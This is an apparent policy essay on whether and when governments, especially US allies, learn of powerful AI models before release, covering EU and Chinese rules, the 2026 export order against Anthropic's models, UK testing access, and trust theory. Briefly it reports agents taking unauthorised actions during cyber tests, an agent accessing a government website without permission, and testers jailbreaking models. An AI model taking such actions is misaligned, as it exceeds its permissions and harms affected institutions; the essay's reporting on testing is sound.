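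The notification gives Brussels little to act on. It is mainly evidence of how much computation a model uses, so it can show that a large model is coming without showing that the model will be good at breaking into banks' computer systems. The act applies to developers that put models on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses a model only to speed up its own research can therefore argue that it does not have to notify anyone. That argument is much weaker if the same model helps run a service that Europeans use.

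Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the act, and it asks for information that the notification doesn't. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally by the day it releases the model in the EU. This is the document a cyber agency would most want early, but the AI Office may not get it until the day of release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the chapter, while Meta refused. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

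China's rules mostly cover what a model tells the public. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* cites a security executive who contrasted the voluntary American system with the filings China has required since 2023. Under those measures, a company whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The accompanying technical standard includes banks of test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer. Many of the risks the standard lists are political, and a model could pass while still being very good at attacking computers.

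The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so an internal model does not have to be filed under them. Another Chinese rule might restrict who can be told about security flaws that such a model finds. Since 2021, the maker of a network product has had to report a security flaw in it to the industry ministry within two days, and people who discover flaws may not give undisclosed ones to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose model found a flaw in European hospital software could warn the software company, but apparently not a European government.

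### What developers promise

Developers' safety policies contain a few promises to inform governments, most of them loosely worded. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to notifying a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard. This trigger was clear and did not depend on release, but the commitment did not extend to other governments. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets a higher threshold. The company aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Those authorities could be in the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, or in any other country, but the company decides which are appropriate and whether telling them would help.

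Neither policy sets an order or deadline for telling governments, so a developer could follow both and most governments could still learn about its system from the press.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, after Trump signed the executive order but before the framework existed. By then it had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, including at White House meetings attended by its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of "critical", the top cyber risk level in the company's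 safety policy.

The White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

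OpenAI accepted the limit, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June. The company sent the government a list of names and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve each customer.

In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making this arrangement "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and "global partners". OpenAI said it had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

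The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official is right about the law, since the executive order rules out using its early-access scheme to create a mandatory licence. But in practice OpenAI had little freedom to refuse. Earlier in June, the export controls on Mythos and Fable had forced Anthropic to take both models offline. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The customer list supports his description better than the official's, because companies that are free to choose their customers don't normally wait for feedback on the names.

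The US government knew about GPT-5.6 about a month before launch day and about six weeks before the general release. OpenAI planned to include some international partners in the second group of customers, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, but OpenAI's executives could not explain how the White House chose whom to approve. A foreign bank or ministry that wanted early access would have had to be on a list that US officials reviewed, with no published criteria or means of appeal.

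### From one government to another

All the rules in the table require a developer to disclose information to a regulator, an auditor or the public. A duty for governments to inform each other would most likely be in the international agreements on AI.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish how they manage severe risks and to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments", as appropriate. The commitments are voluntary, and they single out only home governments, which are the governments most likely to know about a company's system already.

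Governments made a separate statement in Seoul about cooperation on AI safety science, which led to an international network of AI institutes that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They intended to share information about models' capabilities and risks where appropriate, and they have run joint tests. The network gives officials contacts in other member governments, but it does not require members to reveal that a new model exists. China is not a member, and its planned channel with the United States is for incidents.

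Inside the EU, governments have binding duties to inform one another. Under the AI Act, a national authority that finds an AI system on its market to be both risky and in breach of the rules must inform the Commission and the other member states if the problem extends beyond its borders. This duty applies only after the system is on sale.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closer to a general duty. Its parties must, "as appropriate", exchange relevant information about AI that could significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or in the private sector. A government could argue that this covers a model able to shut down hospitals or elections. But the convention lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and its rules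 largely leave out systems still in research and development. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed it in 2024, but signing alone does not bring the duty into force. A state that ratifies it can still decide that telling another government about an unreleased model is not appropriate.

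## Should allies see a model before the public does?

Until June 2026, an allied government that wanted early access to an American model mostly had to persuade the developer, but from then on it also had to persuade the US government. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost the access that Anthropic had just promised it, and in September Britain's AISI did not get early access to a major Anthropic release. Parts of this account rely on anonymous officials, so the table lists the evidence for each event.

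| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Washington orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic's statement; a US official confirmed who sent the order |
| June | ENISA learns that it will not get access after all | Press report |
| 26 June | Selected American organisations may use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic's statement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general use | Think-tank account |
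| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing | Press report, then a letter from AISI's director |
| Early September | AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release | British government statement |
| 10 September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | European Commission statement |
| 24 September | Politico reports a White House request that AISI wait for US tests | Anonymous US and British officials |
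| 12 October | Britain says AISI will test new models before release | Minister's speech; press reports of a US reversal |

### The June order

In early June Anthropic had two new models of the same class. It offered Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos, to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to make it safe for the general public, had been out for only a few days.

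Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

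Export controls restrict which goods and technologies may leave a country. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered a Canadian working in Chicago as well as a bank in Frankfurt. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other companies to consider whether they now needed ways to check their users' nationality.

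The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and it thought the danger was slight. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The administration took the risk more seriously. It was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such systems, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, foreign intelligence services lost very little on 12 June. But the government did not release its evidence, so outsiders had to rely mainly on the company's account.

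Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which numbered more than 100 according to a Reuters source. (The German Marshall Fund dates the return to 30 June, but the earlier date comes from Anthropic's announcement.) Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with extra filters against the jailbreak. Foreign users could then use Fable 5 again, but foreign institutions that wanted Mythos 5 were still waiting.

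### Was the order aimed at allies?

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the US government wanted the models offline for everybody, and that export control was the only legal tool it could use that fast. He thinks many European politicians were mistaken to believe the United States had used a "kill switch" on them.

His case depends on press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners. They had no obvious way to force the company to do so. Export controls can stop a foreigner from using a controlled technology but can't stop an American at home. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than withdraw them,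 and no American agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. On this account, officials treated foreigners differently from Americans because export control law does, and Anthropic's shutdown then gave them the worldwide withdrawal they had wanted.

This is a persuasive reading of 12 June itself. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a member of the House of Lords took the same view four days later, saying that there was "no sinister or hidden agenda" and that American companies had lost the models too. Anthropic was not the only company involved, since Axios reported that OpenAI was already discussing its next model with officials.

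It is less convincing about the two weeks that followed. By 26 June officials had had time to choose who should get Mythos 5 back, and they chose American organisations. That decision left European defenders without the model, even if nobody intended to harm Europe.

Christakis criticises the order on two other grounds. He argues that nationality is a poor guide to danger, because the order cut off a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. He also faults Washington for not consulting its allies or at least notifying them. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, but an official could have phoned London and Brussels in that time without revealing any technical secrets.

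### ENISA waits for Mythos

Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing at the end of May, but in June the agency learned that it would not get access.

Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, told Bloomberg that they still had the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so the company apparently could have offered ENISA the preview instead. It may have judged that too risky while it was negotiating with Washington. Anthropic didn't explain how it decided who kept access, so it is hard to say how far the government was responsible for ENISA's exclusion.

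European agencies could still learn some things second-hand. In May, Anthropic said Glasswing partners could share their findings with outsiders, including regulators and security teams, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. A European agency that had never used the model could therefore learn about a flaw that Cisco found in its own equipment. But Cisco had no reason to search a Portuguese ministry's software, so somebody in Europe needed access to do that.

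On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had made its offer on a weekend that ended 102 days earlier. The White House restrictions explain only part of the delay. Business Standard reported that Anthropic and the EU had also spent months arguing over the type and scope of access. OpenAI was much quicker. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

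A change in European law may have helped ENISA get access. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk became enforceable on 2 August, and the Commission said it would ask for access to models if it needed to. The Commission has not said whether this influenced Anthropic. ENISA still got both models only after launch, and it did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days before the Commission's statement.

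### AISI and Mythos 5.1

In April, Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States that had Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI, the US government and private firms tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. A British minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both June models before release.

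Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model for testing and that this was the first time a major model had bypassed the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that the model had relaxed safeguards. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to please the Trump administration.

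AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear, when it released the model, that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The letter does not show who decided that Britain would go without. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to bring in international partners as soon as possible. CNBC had reported in August that the government now had to approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists, although the White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. If CNBC's sources were right, Anthropic may not have been free to include AISI.

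During those same days, though, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that the Cabinet Office pointed this out when journalists asked about Mythos. So at the beginning of September, either British testing was not completely banned or OpenAI was ignoring a ban.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The account is well sourced, but the text of the request has not been published and the request has no known legal force. After the events of June, a developer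 would still have good reason to take such a request seriously.

A senior US official, also anonymous, told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless the policy only required American testers to start first, in which case AISI could start a few days later and still finish before the public release. With Mythos 5.1, AISI was still waiting weeks after approved American partners had received the model.

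The British government announced a better arrangement on 12 October, when Narayan, the AI minister, said in a London speech that weeks of work with Washington and the developers had let AISI "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the UN and a gathering of AI developers King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it.

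"Retain" was a careful word because, as The Indian Express noted, ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which AISI was already testing. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI's access to Argon is weak evidence that those two companies had resumed the old practice. Narayan also did not say whether American testers would still go first.

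### The case for testing at home first

The official who spoke to Politico said the American policy was in place because the White House wanted to review new models and secure US systems before partners got access. A government owes its own citizens these precautions, and a model that can find thousands of flaws may keep the government's security staff busy for weeks.

But letting AISI run tests in London does not hinder repairs in Washington unless the developer is short of computing power, and Anthropic denied in April that it was. AISI will not attack American systems itself, so its access puts them at greater risk only if it leads to a leak or an attack by someone else. The argument about repairs therefore depends largely on the argument about leaks.

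Allied access can also speed up the repairs. American and European banks, hospitals and ministries run many of the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw that a British tester reports gets fixed for American users too. In June, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter that made a related argument and asked Washington to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund reports that leading voices called the order an own goal that weakened collective defence.

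A delay in getting a model matters more as governments get faster at fixing vulnerabilities. Narayan said in October that Britain's central vulnerability monitoring service had cut the time it takes to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. In two pilots, frontier AI had helped the government identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit. A week's wait for the model matters little when a repair takes 50 days, but with eight-day repairs a British team could find a flaw and fix it well within the 30 days that the June executive order gives American agencies.

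#### Leaks

The worry about leaks is more serious. Every new organisation adds staff, contractors and computers, any of which can fail. Sharing with Britain may also mean sharing with other countries, because one of AISI's tasks is to inform allied governments. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that many countries were extremely interested in learning from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She meant this as good news, but it might worry an American official who wants to control where information goes.

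The risk should be compared with the access that already exists. In late June the US government was willing to let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. Adding one recipient that has tested unreleased models before, and that draws some of its staff from British intelligence agencies, increases the risk only a little. The known lapses around Mythos Preview began in Anthropic's own unsecured files and in an online forum, not with an allied government. This doesn't prove that allied governments are safe, since a successful theft might never become known.

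The answer may differ between allies. Britain's AISI is a single institute with long-standing agreements with developers, whereas the EU's ENISA serves 27 member states, which the US government may not trust equally. The answer also depends on what the developer shares, since AISI can test a model without having its weights.

#### Responsibility

The official's simplest reason was "Because they're American companies". The US government has legal power over these developers, and voters will blame it if one of their models causes a disaster. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that there is a deeper reason, which is that Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. He says a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

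A developer's home government is responsible for it, and so has a good claim to hear about a new model first. That is a weaker reason to keep allies out afterwards, because other countries also suffer when models misbehave. In 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines accessed information on an Australian government website without permission. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records, but it still had to find out what had happened, even though the United States was responsible for OpenAI.

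Some Americans would use access as a bargaining chip. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might see American software sooner if it stopped being "the global leader in censorship", by which he meant its rules on online speech. A government can bargain this way, but whether British testing makes a model safer or more dangerous is a separate question.

#### Better tests, and somebody else to pay for them

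Early access for AISI also benefits the United States. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. That comparison excludes the National Security Agency, which has its own classified tests of cyber capabilities. But AISI specialises in breaking safeguards. In spring 2026 its testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. When the developer fixes such a weakness, American users get a safer product through testing that British taxpayers funded.

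AISI's later work supports the same conclusion. In August it documented unauthorised actions by agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its cyber tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI found no harm outside the laboratory. American testers may well have seen similar behaviour, but a second team using different methods is more likely to catch what the first missed.

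The United States also needs allies' cooperation on the controls meant to keep frontier AI from rivals. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play crucial roles in making advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Their cooperation will be harder to get if they learn about new models from the news.

On balance, the American arguments justify a limited head start and a careful choice of which allies come next, but not making an institute as experienced as AISI wait indefinitely. GPT-6 Astra is a useful precedent because an ally tested the model before the public had it, and neither government has reported any harm from the arrangement.

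### Depending on someone else's model

Even a good arrangement can end suddenly. When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on whether the October deal would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models. McBride is less hopeful. After the Mythos 5.1 report, he called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

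An obvious remedy is a law requiring independent testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said governments should make such testing mandatory because an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation.

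A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It could also address a peer's complaint in the June Lords debate that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of the two Anthropic models and the company had released them regardless. Mythos 5.1 would have been a harder case, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain and there was no sale to block. A British statute also can't overrule an American export order.

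The alternative is to depend less on American models. European governments were already moving in this direction, and on 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission published a package of technological sovereignty measures. According to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, the Commission is aiming for about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services and AI, but has not yet confirmed where the money will come from. The shutdown gave these plans new urgency. French presidential hopefuls from several parties called for home-grown AI, and many people looked to Mistral, a French company and the EU's leading AI developer. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Britain and Singapore.

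The plans have a large gap to close. Mistral's models trail the American ones, and Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that Europe should join an all-out race and would prefer smaller, more efficient models. Those could work for a hospital's paperwork but are riskier for cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model may find a flaw that the defender's model missed. Christakis similarly argues that giving up one of the best defensive tools would leave European defenders weaker, in reply to those who said Europe was better off without the American models.

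Britain is putting £500 million directly into AI companies and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan. A senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, said in the Lords that the institute could train a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions. The minister promised to look into the proposal but put more weight on leverage, meaning technologies that other countries cannot do without. Leverage seems more likely to get Britain early access. A British model could replace some of what the country lost in June, but ministers would learn nothing from it about what an unreleased American model can do. To find that out, they need an American developer or the US government to give them access, and a chip that American companies want to buy would give them something to offer in return.

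## How does learning that it was not told change a government's trust?

Some British officials began to think worse of their American partners when Britain's testers had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, even though the officials learned nothing new about what the model could do.

### Trust as a belief

The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as the belief that another state would rather return cooperation than take advantage of it. By this definition, a government can trust a partner it dislikes. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that this belief is a probability in Kydd's work, so it can rise or fall with the evidence.

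In a made-up example, a government thinks there is a 70% chance that its partner is cooperative. It expects cooperative partners to give advance notice of a powerful AI system 80% of the time. In the other cases they fail to, perhaps because a lawyer objects or nobody thinks of it. It expects exploitative partners to give notice 30% of the time, when it suits them.

Of 100 imaginary partners, 70 are cooperative and 30 are exploitative. Fourteen of the cooperative partners (20%) and 21 of the exploitative ones (70%) stay silent. Only 14 of these 35 silent partners are cooperative, so a government's trust falls from 0.70 to 14/35, or 0.40, when it discovers its partner's silence. Of the 65 partners who give notice, 56 are cooperative, so notice raises trust to 56/65, or 0.86.

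With these numbers, silence lowers trust almost twice as much as notice raises it. A single notice afterwards raises trust from 0.40 to only 0.64, so the partner has to give notice a second time before trust rises above its old level.

### When a government stops cooperating

Losing trust matters most when it changes what a government does. In Kydd's theory, two cooperative states are playing a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but could each catch a hare alone. Cooperating might mean sharing what they know about dangerous models and software flaws, while acting alone might mean keeping those findings secret and funding a national competitor. The table gives invented payoffs for the government that has to choose.

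| | Partner cooperates | Partner goes it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Government cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Government goes it alone | 3 | 2 |

If the government believes with probability p that its partner is cooperative, and assumes that a cooperative partner will cooperate and an exploitative one won't, then cooperating is worth 4p on average. Going it alone is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Cooperating is at least as good as going it alone when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

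When its trust is 0.7, the government narrowly prefers to cooperate, expecting a payoff of 2.8 from cooperation and 2.7 from going it alone. Learning that it was not told lowers its trust to 0.40, where the expected payoffs are 1.6 and 2.4, and it stops cooperating. In an older partnership where trust started at 0.95, the same silence would lower it only to 0.84, and the government would keep cooperating.

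Kydd (2000) is optimistic about repairing trust. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. The risk must be large enough that an exploitative state won't take it just to win trust it can abuse later, but small enough that a cooperative state will still take it.

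Yoder and Haynes tested this in a laboratory. Their players had either cooperative or exploitative incentives, didn't know which kind the other player had, and chose twice whether to cooperate. Medium stakes in the first round worked best, as Kydd predicts. But players with cooperative incentives failed to cooperate much more often than the theory allows, and they did worse when they started with little trust, although low initial trust should not be an obstacle in the theory. Officials may not behave like laboratory players, but if they do, a government that learns it was not told may take longer to trust again than the arithmetic above suggests.

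### Silence where nobody expects notice

Suppose instead that cooperative and exploitative partners both give notice only 10% of the time. Of the 100 imaginary partners, 63 cooperative and 27 exploitative ones stay silent. Cooperative partners make up 63 of those 90, so trust stays at 0.7. The government may be annoyed, but it has no reason to think worse of this partner in particular.

Not being told damages a government's trust only if there is a norm of giving notice and cooperative partners follow it more reliably than exploitative ones. In April 2026 hardly any government could expect to hear about an American model early, so most European agencies could infer little about Anthropic's intentions from hearing nothing. Britain's AISI had more reason to expect notice in September, because it had been testing models before release for years. But if the US government kept Mythos 5.1 from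 Britain, Britain had more reason to revise its opinion of that government than of Anthropic.

A government that was not told about a powerful AI system can attribute the developer's silence to general caution if it believes nobody was told. Finding out that the developer told a neighbour gives it evidence that the developer ranks it below that neighbour, although there may be an innocent reason, such as the neighbour having better testers.

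### Why a partner might keep quiet anyway

A developer or government that keeps quiet gains a head start, worth H, and avoids whatever the other side would have done had it known, a benefit worth R. But the other side may find out, with probability q, and the developer or government would then lose trust worth T. Keeping quiet is worthwhile when H + R is greater than q × T.

With invented values of 3 for the head start, 2 for the avoided reaction and 8 for the trust, silence is worthwhile as long as the chance of discovery is below 5/8, or about 63%. Leaks make discovery likely, as Anthropic found in March 2026 when its draft announcement got out. If the developer plans to announce the model, discovery is certain, because the announcement will show that the developer knew earlier. Silence then brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 8. There is a real chance that the silence will never be discovered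 only if the model stays internal.

The inequality leaves out the trust that notice would have earned, so it slightly overstates the case for silence. It also treats the discloser as one party, but a developer may enjoy the head start while its home government loses an ally's trust, or the home government may insist on secrecy while the ally blames the developer. Either can then choose silence too readily, because the other loses some of the ally's trust.

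A partner that says nothing also damages trust less than one that lies. Suppose cooperative partners would falsely deny having a system 5% of the time when asked, and exploitative ones 50% of the time. Discovering such a denial would cut the government's trust from 0.7 to 0.19, while discovering silence would cut it to 0.40. The government would also have less reason to believe what the partner told it next.

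A false assurance is even worse if the other side relies on it. A government told that "nothing is coming this year" may postpone repairs to its networks and lose that time as well as its trust. Some cases are harder to classify, such as Truman's vague remark to Stalin at Potsdam in 1945 about a new weapon, and Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which did not mention Mythos.

The historical cases that could test this are a biased sample. They are famous because somebody found out and objected publicly, so they can't show how often silence goes unnoticed or does no harm. We can only guess what governments believed from what they said and did, and an angry government may exaggerate its anger to please voters or win concessions. In each case the silence also came with some other harm.

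### Japan and Nixon's trip to China

On 15 July 1971 President Richard Nixon announced on television that his adviser Henry Kissinger had secretly visited Beijing and that he would go there himself. Japan had followed American policy by recognising the government in Taiwan instead of the Communist one, and its diplomats had long worried about a sudden change in that policy. Time reported three weeks later that Koichiro Asakai, a former ambassador to Washington, used to describe a recurring nightmare in which he woke to find that the United States had recognised Communist China without telling Japan.

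Many Japanese thought the United States would not open relations with China without telling Japan first. *U.S.-Japan Relations and the Opening to China* reports that the newspaper Asahi Shimbun assured its readers that Japan would not be left behind, and quoted a former American ambassador who thought the two countries had too much invested in each other. Japan therefore expected to be consulted, and silence damages trust when a government has that expectation.

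Nixon had planned to give some notice. A message of 11 July in *Documents on China, 1969–1972*, a US State Department collection from the Office of the Historian, records his remark that "certain allied governments" would hear before the broadcast. *Cablegram to Canberra*, from the archive of Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), preserves a letter in which Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told his Australian counterpart that he had been informed "a few hours in advance". Many later accounts say he had only minutes. Even a few hours would have been too short for Japan to influence anything or prepare its own policy. On Kydd's reasoning, such late notice should earn little trust, because it requires almost no sacrifice from the discloser and an exploitative partner could give it just as easily.

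Sato first sent his ambassador, Nobuhiko Ushiba, to get an explanation from the secretary of state, and he proposed that Australia also approach Washington so that the two governments could compare what they learned. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, Ushiba complained that the short notice had undermined Japan's traditional policy of close collaboration with the United States. He asked for close consultation on the next problem, who should hold China's seat at the United Nations.

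Japan also began to deal with China independently. Hattori, in *The Nixon Shock*, describes how Sato belatedly tried to contact Beijing and failed because his earlier support for Taiwan had made him an enemy there. His successor, Kakuei Tanaka, took office in July 1972 and went to Beijing that September. Tanaka's daughter told the Associated Press that hawks from his own party came to his house the day before the trip to stop him (Taipei Times, 2022). In Beijing, Tanaka signed a communiqué establishing relations with China. Japan had been waiting for Washington, but it established relations more than six years before the United States did in 1979.

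The alliance still held. In October 1971 the two countries settled a long quarrel over Japanese textile exports, and in November the US Senate approved the return of Okinawa to Japan by 84 votes to 6, according to the Nixon Foundation (2015). Nixon sent Sato a confidential telegram of thanks and regret. The next year, Kissinger told Sato and his foreign minister about another trip in advance, in an attempt to repair the trust that the earlier lack of notice had damaged. In his report to Nixon, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he explained that he wanted to show that the Americans were taking them into their confidence.

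It is hard to know how much Nixon's silence contributed to Tanaka's trip. A month after the China broadcast, Nixon imposed a surcharge on imports and ended the dollar's link to gold. These measures hurt Japan, and Schaller reports in *The Nixon 'Shocks' And U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations* that Nixon privately described them as a way to "stick it to the Japanese". In October the United Nations gave Taiwan's seat to Beijing. After these events, Japan might well have moved towards China even if Nixon had telephoned Sato weeks before the broadcast.

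The Americans had a grievance too. In 1969 Sato had secretly promised to limit textile exports without consulting the manufacturers or ministries whose help he needed, and then he couldn't deliver. The British journalist Henry Brandon, who interviewed Nixon and Kissinger, later wrote that Nixon deliberately kept Sato in the dark because of this broken promise. Kissinger gave a milder explanation in his memoirs, that he and his colleagues had little grasp of Japanese culture and psychology. If Brandon is right, the Japanese had good reason to trust Nixon less, but if the cause was mostly clumsiness, they may have read too much into Nixon's silence. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that such mistakes are common, and that states with compatible aims often fail to cooperate because officials misjudge each other's motives.

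### France and the submarines

In 2016 Australia chose a French company, now called Naval Group, to build it twelve conventionally powered submarines. On 15 September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security pact under which Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines instead. The three had been negotiating in secret for months. France learned of the pact only hours before the announcement and lost a programme that Australia by then expected to cost about A$90 billion.

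On 30 August, 16 days before the announcement, French and Australian ministers issued a joint statement that stressed the importance of the submarine programme. A French reader would have taken this as Australia's assurance that the programme was going ahead. The Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, said he had told President Emmanuel Macron in June that conventional submarines might no longer meet Australia's needs. Macron did not accept that this amounted to notice, and when reporters asked him in October whether he thought Morrison had lied, he answered, "I don't think, I know."

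France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra on 17 September, the first time it had done so to the United States. Relations with the United States recovered fairly quickly. Within a week, President Joe Biden and Macron issued a joint statement acknowledging that open consultation among allies would have helped, and the ambassador was back in Washington by the end of the month. Biden later called the handling "clumsy" and said he had thought France already knew.

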